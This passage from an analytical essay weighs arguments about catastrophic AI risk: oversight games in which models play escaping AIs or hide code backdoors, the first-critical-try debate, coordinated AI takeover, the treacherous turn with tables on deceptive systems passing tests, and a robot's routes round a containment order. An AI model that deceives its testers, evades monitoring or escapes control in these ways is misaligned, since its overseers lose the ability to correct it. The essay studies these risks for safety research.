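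They also apply the reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should believe safety reports. The estimated risk would then be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, still a hundred times the reported risk.

Adding a second, independent argument can reduce the risk much more than making the first more precise. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the risk of disaster when both fail is still one in a thousand, the second term falls from one in a million to one in a billion. The layers in the black hole argument are valuable for this reason. They aren't fully independent, since they all rely on some of the same physics, but a mistake about evaporation needn't imply a mistake about old stars.

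### An equivalent figure for AI

Nothing comparable exists for superintelligence. Physicists in 1945 knew a good deal about how nuclei repel each other and how hot electrons radiate, so they could make each uncertain assumption as dangerous as possible and still find that the reaction would die out. Taking the same approach to a superintelligence means assuming that it wants something incompatible with human life and can get it, which leaves no safety margin. A better analysis would need a theory that shows the limits of what a trained system will want or be able to do.

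There is no good equivalent of cosmic rays either. A paperclip maximiser that spread into space might be visible from a great distance, and astronomers haven't reported one. But nobody knows whether any other civilisation has ever built a superintelligence, so *n* could be zero. A machine that spread at nearly the speed of light would raise the same problem as the bubble, because people would have almost no time to see it before it arrived.

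The figures quoted for the risk from AI are therefore judgements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes p(doom), the usual shorthand, as a best guess, and notes that some people use it to mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. That is more than 30,000 times Compton's supposed threshold, but Hubinger wasn't reporting the result of a calculation, so the ratio doesn't show that he has found a risk that much larger than the bomb's.

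In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers start calculating the "Compton constant", which they define as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. Tegmark, a co-author, had helped to correct the collider argument. They argue that better estimates would matter for policy, as Compton's estimate is supposed to have done. They call the Compton story apocryphal, and theirs is the paper that gives his figure as three in 100,000.

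Their method uses games in which one language model, the Houdini, tries to get past another, the Guard. In one game the Houdini hides a fault in a computer program and the Guard looks for it. In another the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company. From the results, Engels and colleagues give the models Elo ratings, the chess rating system in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. They estimate how each side's rating in a game changes with the model's general ability.

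This lets them model a plan in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to work. If there were four steps and each had a 90% chance of working, the whole chain would hold about 66% of the time. For a final system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, they estimate the best achievable success rates as follows:

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
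|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (find the hidden traitor) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargames (escape from the company) | 9.4% |

The result for debate is worse than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

None of these figures is a Compton constant, and Engels and colleagues don't present them as one. The Houdinis were ordinary models told to pretend to escape, which is very different from escaping. In the code game, the faults were often obvious to humans. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although one undetected failure could spoil the next check. Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic games will give a usable estimate.

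They also point out that a single probability isn't enough if the danger recurs. Suppose people have to bring a new generation of AI under control every year, and each attempt has a 10% chance of failing permanently. The chance of still being in control after *t* years is 0.9ᵗ, which falls below a half after about six and a half years. If each attempt had a three-in-a-million chance of failing, that would take about 231,000 years.

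The correction for flawed arguments would hardly change an estimate as high as 10%, but it would matter a great deal if a developer reported a very low one. Suppose the games gave a risk of one in a billion, but there was a 10% chance that results from games don't carry over to a superintelligence, and a 10% risk of disaster if they don't. The overall risk would be about 1%. If the risk of disaster in that case stayed at 10%, the developer could reach Compton's three in a million only by showing that the chance of the results not carrying over was no more than about one in 33,000.

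## The argument that humanity gets only one attempt

The best-known argument for pessimism about AI also depends on whether results from weak systems carry over to strong ones. Yudkowsky featured it prominently in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of mental work. In MIRI's copy of the list, he writes that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", and that most of the danger comes from this. A critical try is one whose failure rules out any further attempt. Yudkowsky agrees that people can learn all sorts of things from systems too weak to kill them, but argues that a bad enough mistake with a strong enough system would leave nobody to learn from it.

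As in his interview with Harris, he accepts that alignment is possible. He thinks that if people could jump back four years every time an AI destroyed everything, they would find out within a century which ideas worked. He would settle for a powerful AI that did one very large and useful job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

### Before and After

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the period when no AI could kill everyone "Before" and the period when one could "After". Together with the 2022 list, this gives an argument with roughly five steps:

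1. At some point, people will run an AI, or a group of AIs, that could kill everyone if it tried.
2. Until then, they can test their methods only on AIs that couldn't.
3. The two kinds of AI differ in ways that could affect how they behave.
4. So a method that has passed every test must still work in conditions where nobody has tried it.
5. If it doesn't work there, everyone dies and nobody can try again.

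This resembles the validation argument about the paperclip order, but it applies to every method of aligning an AI, not only to a written requirement.

In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that humanity can't avoid the problem by choosing not to run such an AI, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. A cautious developer who built only weak systems would not stop them. He thought that stopping them would require an AI that could do something as drastic as burning every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI. He meant this as a rough indication of how powerful the AI would have to be, not as a recommendation, and an AI that could do it could also kill everyone.

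Yudkowsky and Soares now want everyone to suspend all efforts to make machines think, according to a Lawfare review of their book. If people did this and kept to it, nobody would ever run the dangerous AI, so the argument starts from a forecast that they won't.

The supplement explains why the two periods differ with an analogy in which you consider making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town and see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can beat him up. He also has no army, so you can't find out whether he would use one to intimidate parliament.

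Unlike Bob, who remains the same person, an AI may change a great deal as it becomes a superintelligence, or it may build successors whose internals are unlike its own. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that when researchers apply anything they learned from studying a mind Before to a mind After, they rely on an untested theory of how minds change.

Researchers could try to fake the opportunity by convincing a weak AI that it could seize power and watching what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for this differs from one that wouldn't, and that being told you have a weapon differs from having built it and understanding how it works. Passing the test therefore wouldn't prove that an AI is safe, but if the AI tried to seize power, that would still be a strong reason not to build a more capable version.

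The 2022 list gives a rough estimate of how much such tests would miss. Suppose a superintelligence would deliberately look more aligned than it is. If we know nothing about the order in which the problems with superintelligence appear and guess that this one comes in the middle, about half will first appear after it. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky says this would help to the extent that they correctly predict the problems, succeed in producing them, and find solutions that still work when the problems appear for real. He says it sounds hard to do this for all the really dangerous ones. The estimate of half assumes that we know nothing about the order, so researchers who have seen the order in which some of the problems appear could improve on it.

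### A lander, a probe and a line of forts

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), partly because he thought people kept misunderstanding it. He discusses three historical failures, each illustrating a different difficulty.

Viking 1 was a NASA lander that worked on the surface of Mars for six years. Its engineers knew that nobody could repair it in person, so they designed it to accept software updates by radio. On 11 November 1982, NASA sent an update to help with the ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive a correction. Yudkowsky's point is that a distant machine is still out of reach even if it has a clever remote repair system, so people can't fix it when the fault is in that system. An AI's off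 switch is a repair system of this kind. It can break, and unlike the lander, the AI may have a reason to break it.

Yudkowsky uses the Mars Observer probe to illustrate the danger of novel conditions. The probe cost $813 million, and NASA lost contact with it after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had probably leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had experience from earlier probes, but tests on the ground could not reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky accepts that the earlier knowledge helped, and thinks the mission would have failed much sooner without it, but it wasn't enough. He adds that NASA understood its probe far better than anyone understands what happens inside an AI.

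A former aerospace engineer replied with figures on cubesats, which are very small satellites made from standard parts. Until about 2009, roughly half never made contact or went silent within days of launch. The failure rate later fell to around 20%, partly because builders could buy parts that had already flown. This supports Yudkowsky's view of first attempts, but it also shows that people improve quickly when they can try again.

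The Maginot Line was a chain of forts that France began building in 1929 to stop a German invasion. It left a gap at the Ardennes forest. French commanders expected an army to take at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the forest, which would give them time to move troops there. In 1940 the Germans got through too quickly for that, and France fell.

French soldiers could lose a skirmish without losing the country, and France tried many things besides forts, but Yudkowsky counts all of this as one attempt. He compares it to an athletic shoe company, which can make any number of bad prototypes but will probably go bankrupt only once. He also uses the Maginot Line to answer people who expect AI to improve gradually. The German army crossed the border one battalion at a time, but France couldn't rebuild its forts between battalions.

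Another commenter described all three cases as failures of control, in which a system goes off course faster than anyone can correct it. NASA lost its only means of correcting Viking and didn't notice that Mars Observer needed correcting. France overestimated its own speed and underestimated Germany's. This description is useful because, instead of asking what counts as one attempt, people can try to estimate how fast a system goes off course and how fast they can correct it.

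The three examples were chosen because they failed, so they can't show how often first attempts go wrong. A commenter on the post pointed out that the German plan was also a single attempt and that it worked.

### Drinking from an unfamiliar bottle

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already asked, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), when a single attempt should worry us. Sipping from a newly bought bottle of water is in one sense a critical try, because if the water contains a deadly poison, you won't learn from your mistake. People do it every day without alarm because poisoning is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith gives a similar example of a small, novel experiment near a supervolcano. If it set off an eruption that killed everyone, nobody could try again, but we may have good evidence that it won't.

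A critical try is therefore alarming only if failure is fairly likely. Carlsmith thinks this may well be true of AI, but it needs a separate argument, because the permanence of extinction doesn't make it more probable.

Carlsmith also separates having only one attempt from being unable to learn enough beforehand. People landed on the Moon the first time they tried. He says people generally manage such things by practising where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough that they can be confident before the real attempt. He suspects much of the worry about AI is really that nobody can practise this way with it. That might be true, for instance because AIs would work against attempts to learn their motives, but it doesn't follow from there being only one attempt.

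So the five steps show only that people must rely on a method in conditions where nobody has tried it, which was also true of the Moon landing. To conclude that disaster is likely, Yudkowsky must also claim that evidence from weaker AIs is too unlike the real case, or too scarce, to make success likely.

### Who could take over

For Carlsmith, the first critical try comes when AIs first have a decisive strategic advantage. This is the position of an AI, or a group of AIs, that would succeed if it tried to take over the world. He distinguishes four kinds:

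| Kind of advantage | Who has it | What would lead to disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI that needs no help from other AIs | That AI tries to take over |
| Coordination | A group of AIs able to work together | All of them try, and they cooperate |
| Short-term correlation | AIs that need not be cooperating | They all make harmful grabs for power within a short period |
| Long-term correlation | AIs that need not be cooperating | They all make harmful grabs for power, perhaps over a long period |

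Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no AI ever has a unilateral advantage. This might be possible if power stays widely spread and defences keep improving. But the natural defence against a superintelligent AI hacker is another superintelligent AI, and the two might be able to take over together. People could rely partly on simpler tools whose workings they can check. They could also stop the AIs from communicating privately, though Carlsmith thinks this would be difficult with highly superintelligent ones.

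AIs that can't communicate might still act at about the same time, each for its own reasons. A war might weaken everyone's defences and make a grab for power attractive to many AIs at once. One AI's rebellion might also encourage others to join in, hoping for a share of the spoils. People have a better chance if the attempts are further apart. If one AI escapes in January and another in July, people may have dealt with the first escape before the second happens.

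If a takeover requires several AIs to misbehave, that is much less reassuring when they share the same faults. Suppose it requires ten AIs, and each has a 20% chance of being willing to take part. The chance that all ten are willing is about one in ten million if their motives are independent, but it may be close to 20% if they are copies of the same model.

Relying on several AIs also makes testing harder. An investigator who examines one AI on its own can't see what it would do if nine others had already rebelled. Yudkowsky and Soares object that people would get only one chance to try having superintelligences police each other. That seems right, but Carlsmith's distinctions still matter, because people may be able to delay some of these situations and learn in the meantime. They may not know when the first critical try is happening, though, and they could face another even if they get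 through it safely.

### Learning from small mistakes

Soon after Yudkowsky's list appeared, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano responded with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks Yudkowsky often goes from this to claiming that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot through trial and error, as in ordinary research and development, and points out that they already have toy models of alignment failures. He says that he is mostly stating his disagreements without arguing for them, so the post mainly records his opinions.

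The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a system that took its orders too literally would fail in low-stakes use before anyone gave it power.

Suppose an office manager asks a new AI assistant to make sure the office never runs out of paper, and the assistant spends the year's budget on paper. The manager sends most of it back, and the firm doesn't put the assistant in charge of a paperclip factory. On this view, the paperclip story leaves out how the machine came to control so much metal and machinery. Somebody must have given it that control, and people usually want to see good work on small jobs first.

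This is a strong reply to the familiar version of the story, in which the machine follows a bad order, but it relies on employers being patient. A firm that fears its competitors might promote the assistant after a week, or decide that the mistake with the paper was a one-off. The reply also relies on the fault showing up in a small job, though a machine that misreads orders about paper will probably misread other orders too.

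The reply is much weaker against a machine that understands exactly what the manager means and wants something else.

### The treacherous turn

A misaligned AI that orders office paper has a good reason to order a sensible amount, because doing the job well could get it more responsibility. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called it a treacherous turn when an AI obeys people only until it is strong enough to defeat them.

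The earlier formula for the probability of misalignment after a pass assumed that aligned systems always pass. Suppose instead that they pass 98% of the time, and that 20% of candidate systems are misaligned. With *c* again as the chance that a misaligned system passes, the probability becomes

0.2*c* / (0.2*c* + 0.8 × 0.98).

If misaligned systems are careless and pass only 30% of the time, this is 0.06/0.844, or about 7%. If they pass on purpose, 98% of the time, their results look exactly like those of aligned systems, and the probability stays at 20%. There may also be a mixture, with half of the misaligned systems careless and half deceptive. The table shows what happens as a system passes more tests, assuming that each test gives it a fresh chance to slip:

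| Tests passed | All misaligned systems careless | All deceptive | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.1% | 20% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 20% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 20% | 11.4% |
| Very many | Almost 0% | 20% | 11.1% |

In the mixed case, repeated tests eventually remove nearly all the careless systems. That leaves 10 deceptive systems for every 80 aligned ones, or about 11% of the total, and further tests don't lower that share. Years of successful low-stakes work would have the same effect as a long series of tests, so Narayanan and Kapoor's reply addresses the risk from careless systems but not from deceptive ones.

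A deceptive system might even pass more often than an honest one, because it has more to lose. If it passes 99.9% of the time and honest systems pass 98% of the time, then in the all-deceptive case a system with 100 straight passes has a 63% chance of being misaligned, and its perfect record is evidence of misalignment.

The calculation that makes repeated testing look hopeless assumes that every test is of the same kind. Suppose that after many ordinary tests in the mixed case, somebody invents a test of a system's internals that every aligned system passes and half of the deceptive ones fail. A single pass would reduce the risk from 11.1% to about 5.9%, which is more than any number of further behavioural tests could do.

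A deceptive system also has to detect when it is safe to stop pretending. If it mistakes a test for a real opportunity, people may catch it. A later section covers the experimental question of how often current models recognise tests.

The calculation also includes only a system's own results, although people can learn about one system by catching another in a lie. If a laboratory trains ten systems in the same way and catches two of them lying, it has learned something about the other eight. Sam Marks, another researcher, suggested in a comment on Christiano's post that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to improve their methods.

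Training systems not to deceive would be very helpful if it changed whatever was producing the deception. But training them until nobody catches them lying might leave only the better liars. Yudkowsky's list includes a similar worry, that a problem may disappear after a first patch and return when the AI is more capable. Researchers would then need another way to tell an honest system from a better liar, because both could pass the old test.

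### Is it only a disagreement about how much carries over?

Commenters on *Irretrievability* argued at length. One collected earlier remarks by Christiano, Marks, Carlsmith and a researcher named Buck as examples of the views Yudkowsky was attacking. This commenter thought the remarks misrepresented the main point, although some also made valid points of their own. Others found the remarks perfectly reasonable. One replied that everyone quoted seemed to accept that there would be a critical try, and that the real disagreement had to be about how much of what people learned from weaker AIs would carry over to it. This commenter thought nothing in Yudkowsky's post could settle that.

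Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had always been asking whether people could learn enough, while critics kept replying that people could learn something. One defender compared this to a painter who asks whether she will sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent and is told only that selling paintings brings in money.

Marks then explained that, in his view, each level of AI ability carries some chance of a catastrophe from which people can't recover, and work with weaker AIs can reduce that chance substantially. How much it helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones. He agreed that the disagreement was about quantity, and said that the post hadn't changed his mind.

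This seems to me mostly right, but "how much" covers several different questions.

Some commenters questioned how the learning would work. One drew on the old worry that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. If you fear that a bomb of a certain size will do this, he argued, it doesn't help to test one a tenth as powerful, then one twice as powerful as that, and so on. He said people sometimes talk about gradual progress in AI without explaining how the early steps make the later ones safer. Another commenter argued that forecasters can usually learn something from similar cases, so anyone who says that one step will be completely different from all the previous ones should explain why.

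Even people who agree about how similar two AIs are may disagree about how similar they need to be. A pessimist may think one important difference can ruin a plan, while an optimist expects most differences not to matter. Yudkowsky tries to show that the difference is huge by comparing the jump to superintelligence with Mars Observer's jump from the test chamber to space. He thinks it would be absurd to claim that the AI's jump is smaller. He may be right, but the probe's surroundings changed, whereas an AI's abilities and opportunities would change, and nobody has a scale for comparing the two. The comparison gives us good reason to expect surprises, but no way to estimate how likely they are to be fatal.

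It is also unclear which event would be the critical try. Many researchers hope to hand AI safety work over to AIs. The critical try might then be the handover, the first moment when those AIs could win by conspiring, or the launch of the superintelligence they eventually build. Evidence gathered beforehand could apply well to one of these events and poorly to another.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who works at the AI Futures Project, proposed treating "first" and "critical" as separate properties. A flight in a space capsule identical to ten that have already flown safely is critical for the astronauts inside, but it isn't much of a first try. Sending a rocket into orbit when nothing has reached space before is much more of a first try. People could make an AI launch less of a first try by testing the AI in very realistic conditions that it can't recognise as a test. They could make the launch less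 critical by adding monitoring and layers of protection, so that humanity could survive a failure.

Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. If there were only one, and people were as optimistic as usual, he would put the chance of success at about two in three. Two independent tries with those odds would give about a 56% chance of at least one failure. After accounting for competitive pressure and the poor understanding of how AI works, he put the chance of failure at 80 or 90% if the companies race ahead as planned. He said he had no neat way to calculate this figure, but it shows that much of his pessimism comes from how companies behave.

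In another, blunter exchange on the same point, one commenter hoped that tools for reading an AI's internals would turn a critical failure into an ordinary one, because people would notice it in time. Someone replied that the company would carry on anyway, because otherwise OpenAI would catch up. If that is true, better evidence won't save anyone unless somebody acts on it, and no experiment on a weak AI can show whether they will.

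### The climber and the chalk

So far, both sides have assumed that fixing the failures people can see is at least harmless. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, question this with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will let her get higher before she falls, so it would be kinder to refuse.

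They think AI may be similar. If a serious failure is certain, if a more powerful AI will do more damage when it fails, and if safety work allows the AI to become more powerful before that happens, then safety work makes the first failure worse. They define a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, so they don't object to correcting minor mistakes. But a developer who keeps fixing small faults may postpone the first large one until the AI is in charge of much more.

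Suppose that a failure this year would kill 10,000 people, and that the toll grows tenfold with each year of delay. Safety work that postpones the failure by three years raises the toll to 10 million. If the same work might also prevent the failure, it needs a 99.9% chance of doing so to bring the expected number of deaths back to 10,000. If the toll only doubles each year, it reaches 80,000 after three years, and an 87.5% chance is enough. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how fast the danger grows, though it doesn't require failure to be certain.

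Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. To an optimist who says that safety will improve faster than danger, they answer that safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and that preventing harm takes precision that causing it doesn't. They add that an AI that helps with safety could also help with destruction. They compare this to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman may be ahead most of the time, but Luthor needs to win only once to cause a disaster, and the disaster will be worse the later he wins.

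Others may accept that failures will happen and try to limit the damage, as one might put a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary precautions, but they doubt that these could cope with a final catastrophe and worry that they would delay the failure. They concede, which weakens their case, that handles fixed to the rock would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down, so she might climb higher and still be better off. Some safety measures for AI could work in the same way.

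A third reply is that people should look beyond the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first explosion bigger, because the town is now the first target, but you should obviously still save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but answer that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway, and that an AI with a good safety record may attract more money and bring a final disaster forward.

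People might also learn from a bad fall and climb more carefully afterwards. Cappelen and colleagues respond that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. This response is too quick, because the suggestion is that later climbs would be different. They admit in a footnote that they have no decisive argument against someone who hopes that one terrible failure would end climbing for good.

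Their argument also applies less well to extinction, because once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher doesn't make the fall any worse. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that AI could do even worse things than kill everyone. But if extinction is the worst outcome, delaying a disaster that would already kill everyone gives people more time to live and perhaps to prevent it.

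Some safety work can prevent a dangerous attempt altogether, because a test can lead a developer to stop. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, suggest that people who hope to survive through a ban on more powerful AI should use accidents to help bring about the ban. A small accident could help only if it happened early enough and people took it seriously. They might instead repair the fault, declare the system safer than before, and give it more to do.

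## Could theory settle the question without building the system?

Kovarik and colleagues recommend looking for theoretical answers because a full trial might kill everyone and small accidents might come too late. But they suspect that any model simple enough to solve would leave out what makes AI dangerous. They consider only AI that pursues goals its designers didn't intend, and they assume no limit on how powerfully it can pursue them.

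### Goals pursued to the extreme

Goodhart's law, from economics, says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, as with the call centre that paid staff by the number of finished calls. Kovarik and colleagues formulate an "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", the hypothesis that virtually any goal people could specify would end in human extinction if a system pursued it to the extreme. They don't take a position on whether it is true.

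They call this the weak version because it covers only the extreme case. It does not specify how much optimisation (roughly, how hard and how capably a system pursues its goal) would be fatal, or whether any machine could reach that level, so someone who thinks the risk from AI is small could accept it.

A companion post, *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, distinguishes two claims. The first is that every misspecified goal becomes dangerous at some level of optimisation, which may differ from goal to goal. The second is that a single level of optimisation is dangerous for every misspecified goal. Suppose the goals are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and goal *n* becomes dangerous at *n* units of optimisation. The first claim is then true, but the second is false because every level leaves some goals harmless. At 50 units, for example, goal 51 is still harmless.

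In such a world, developers could stay safe by limiting how hard the machine optimises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the related argument that errors in specifying and learning a goal can be contained if optimisation is limited, but otherwise lead to loss of control. To set a limit, though, developers need to know roughly where the danger starts, and the weak version gives no figure.

### The rocket and the Moon

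Kovarik and colleagues ask what a model would need to contain before anyone could use it to check an argument for the hypothesis. They don't try to prove or refute the hypothesis itself. They explain their method with a story about a rocket.

Alice has built a rocket and is sure that it will land on the Moon. Bob objects that the rocket is pointing at the Moon's current position, and the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. An accurate prediction would take calculus, which may not exist yet in their world. But they could check Bob's argument with a much cruder model, as long as it includes everything the argument depends on: the rocket's direction, the Moon's movement and the length of the journey. A drawing with a stationary Moon could not test his argument, however accurate it was in other ways.

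Passing this check doesn't make a model good enough. A drawing with a moving Moon might leave out the Moon's width, and a wide enough Moon could still be in the way when the rocket arrived. Alice and Bob must also have tried to make the model accurate, since otherwise they could invent a speed for the Moon. Even if they find that Bob's argument is wrong, the rocket could miss for some other reason.

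### Four steps and a chalk circle

For AI, Bob's part is played by an argument with four steps, which Kovarik and colleagues consider representative but not necessarily the best available:

1. People will specify their values imperfectly, because it is hard to define concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" in terms of physics.
2. A system with an imperfect goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources.
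3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. People would also be likely to object, which could give the system a reason to kill them first.
4. Restrictions won't stop a powerful enough system, because the real world offers many ways round them.

One might answer the first step by correcting the goal as problems appear. Kovarik and colleagues think such methods are promising but not a complete solution. A system trained continually on human feedback could end up maximising human approval over the long run, which is another goal that could go wrong.

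They illustrate the fourth step with a robot that is known to seek power but is good at answering hard questions, such as how to cure cancer. Its owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could promise to put somebody in charge of the Earth if they follow its instructions. It could build a second robot out of spare parts, and the order to stay in the circle wouldn't cover that robot. It could damage its cameras so it can't see the chalk, or discover an unknown weakness in human minds and use it to make the guard withdraw the order. The robot needs only one such route, so the owners have to block all of them, including any they haven't thought of.

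### What the model must contain

Each step of the argument gives a condition that a model must meet.

A model can test the first step only if human concerns are not among its basic parts. If an agent has two actions labelled "help" and "harm", its designer can just penalise "harm". Likewise, if one square on a grid stands for extinction, the designer can penalise entering that square. Nothing in the real world has such a label, and most of the difficulty is working out which actions are harmful.

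The second step requires a world in which the agent can change or dismantle nearly everything. Gather Town, a virtual space for online conferences, doesn't qualify because its many parts are inert. The third step requires extinction to be a possible outcome. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, a player can crash the boat, which might count as the captain's death but not as extinction.

For the fourth step, the model needs at least one way for the agent to get round restrictions. It might contain other agents that respond flexibly, let the agent copy itself, or place every restriction inside the world where the agent can reach it. It might also contain possibilities the designer doesn't know about. Coast Runners has this last feature to a limited degree, because an AI player exploited the game by going round in circles.

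Two further conditions apply to any argument. First, someone must have chosen or built the model to try to represent its subject accurately. Chess meets this condition as a model of two people playing chess, but not as a model of a medieval war. Second, for rigorous results, an outstanding team of experts must be able to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal of interest and prove that it is nearly optimal.

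The table applies the conditions to three examples. The first is the small model in which an agent chooses between a permanent "off" state and several others. The second is a copy of the Earth inside the shooting game Doom, where every living person controls a character and can talk to players nearby, but nothing in the game affects what people do outside it. The third is the real world.

| Condition | "Off" model | Earth inside Doom | Real world |
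|---|---|---|---|
| An attempt at accuracy | Debatable | No | Yes |
| Human concerns are hard to define | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nearly everything can be dismantled | No | No | Yes |
| Extinction is possible | Only if someone labels a state that way | Yes | Yes |
| Restrictions can be got round | No | Yes | Yes |
| Experts can solve it | Yes | No | No |

Anyone can solve the "off" model in a few lines, but it has no people in it and nothing to take apart. The Doom world has players who want to have fun, which is hard to define, and the agent can persuade them to help it. But most of the scenery is inert, so an agent that wanted resources would have little reason to take it apart. Nobody can solve the real world, though it meets all the other conditions.

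Kovarik and colleagues suspect that this trade-off is general, because each condition seems to make a model more complicated. If they are right, nobody can analyse the models that could show whether the argument works. In a post introducing the paper, they add that computer scientists using their usual methods would have been unlikely to find evidence of the danger even if it were real. The lack of a mathematical proof that AI is dangerous is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, and the lack of a proof that it is safe is likewise weak evidence that it is dangerous.

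The trade-off is only a suspicion, and requiring experts to find the best strategy may be too demanding. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved, without finding any optimal strategy, that every such strategy in their model would take resources from a region the agent was indifferent to. The Los Alamos physicists likewise put limits on a reaction that they couldn't predict in detail. A complicated model might allow similar partial results, but nobody seems to have obtained one for a model that meets all the other conditions. Even a model that can't be solved could be useful for experiments.

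### Splitting the question into parts

Kovarik and colleagues hope that people can divide the question into independent parts and study each with a manageable model. This should work better for refuting the argument than for confirming it, because the argument needs all four steps and a convincing refutation of one is enough. If somebody proved that a certain kind of confinement would hold against any agent, the fourth step would fail, and nobody would have to define happiness. But the proof would have to cover every way out, including those that rely on persuading people, so the model would soon become complicated again.

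To confirm the argument, researchers would have to combine their results, and they could multiply the probabilities of the four steps only if the steps were independent. There is good reason to doubt that they are. An AI facing human opposition might need fewer resources to kill people than to lock them up, just as executing a criminal takes fewer resources than jailing one. To prefer locking them up, it would need to have absorbed human values to a fair degree, and according to the first step, that is hard to arrange. So researchers can't study the third step properly without assuming something about the first.

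The list of conditions may also be too short. One commenter on the introductory post pointed out that even an AI indifferent to people might keep them alive if it expected to meet another AI, perhaps in the distant future, that would reward it for doing so. For predicting literal extinction, a model that left out such bargains would be as useless as one with a stationary Moon. Kovarik had already told another commenter that the method doesn't depend on choosing literal extinction, and suggested "full loss-of-control to AIs" instead. That would avoid the problem, but the question would then be about loss of control rather than extinction.

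### No program can check every program

Computer science offers a firmer negative result, but about a different question. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no program can always tell correctly, from any AI's code and input, whether running that AI would harm people.

Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed that no program can do this correctly in every case. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain why with a library catalogue that states whether each book will ever have a sequel. If an author looks up his own book and does the opposite, the catalogue is wrong. A program can likewise run a halting checker on its own code and do the opposite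 of what the checker predicts. The result extends to harm because, for any program *T*, one can write a new program that first runs *T* in isolation and then harms somebody. The new program does harm only if *T* stops, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Jilk described his similar result about obeying rules as unsurprising.

The proof rules out only a checker that always answers and is always right. A checker could instead approve a program only when it found a proof of safety, and otherwise answer "don't know". It would fail to approve some safe programs, but it would never approve a dangerous one if its definition of harm was correct. In practice, though, it might never approve a superintelligence worth having.

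Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that print as many symbols as possible before stopping. A program with five internal states needs only ten rules, yet when they wrote, there were still about 40 such programs that people believed would run forever but couldn't prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. People were therefore able to solve these particular cases without a general method, but it took 35 years from the discovery of the record holder, and these programs are vastly simpler than any modern AI.

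Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build AI from parts already proven safe, using only operations that preserve that safety, instead of checking an arbitrary finished system. They note that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input, so it always stops, and in principle somebody could check its answer to every possible input. But there are 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) possible black-and-white pictures 28 pixels square, which is too many to check.

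They prefer to add a "judge", a program that examines each output and replaces any unacceptable one with something harmless. This guarantees that every output meets the judge's standard, but somebody still has to write that standard, as with Jilk's filter for actions.

An AI agent is harder to assess because it runs the network in a loop, and the loop may never end. In a 2024 preprint of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They add that this makes it possible in principle to determine whether the agent is aligned, but doesn't make it aligned. The agent could still do a great deal of damage before it stops.

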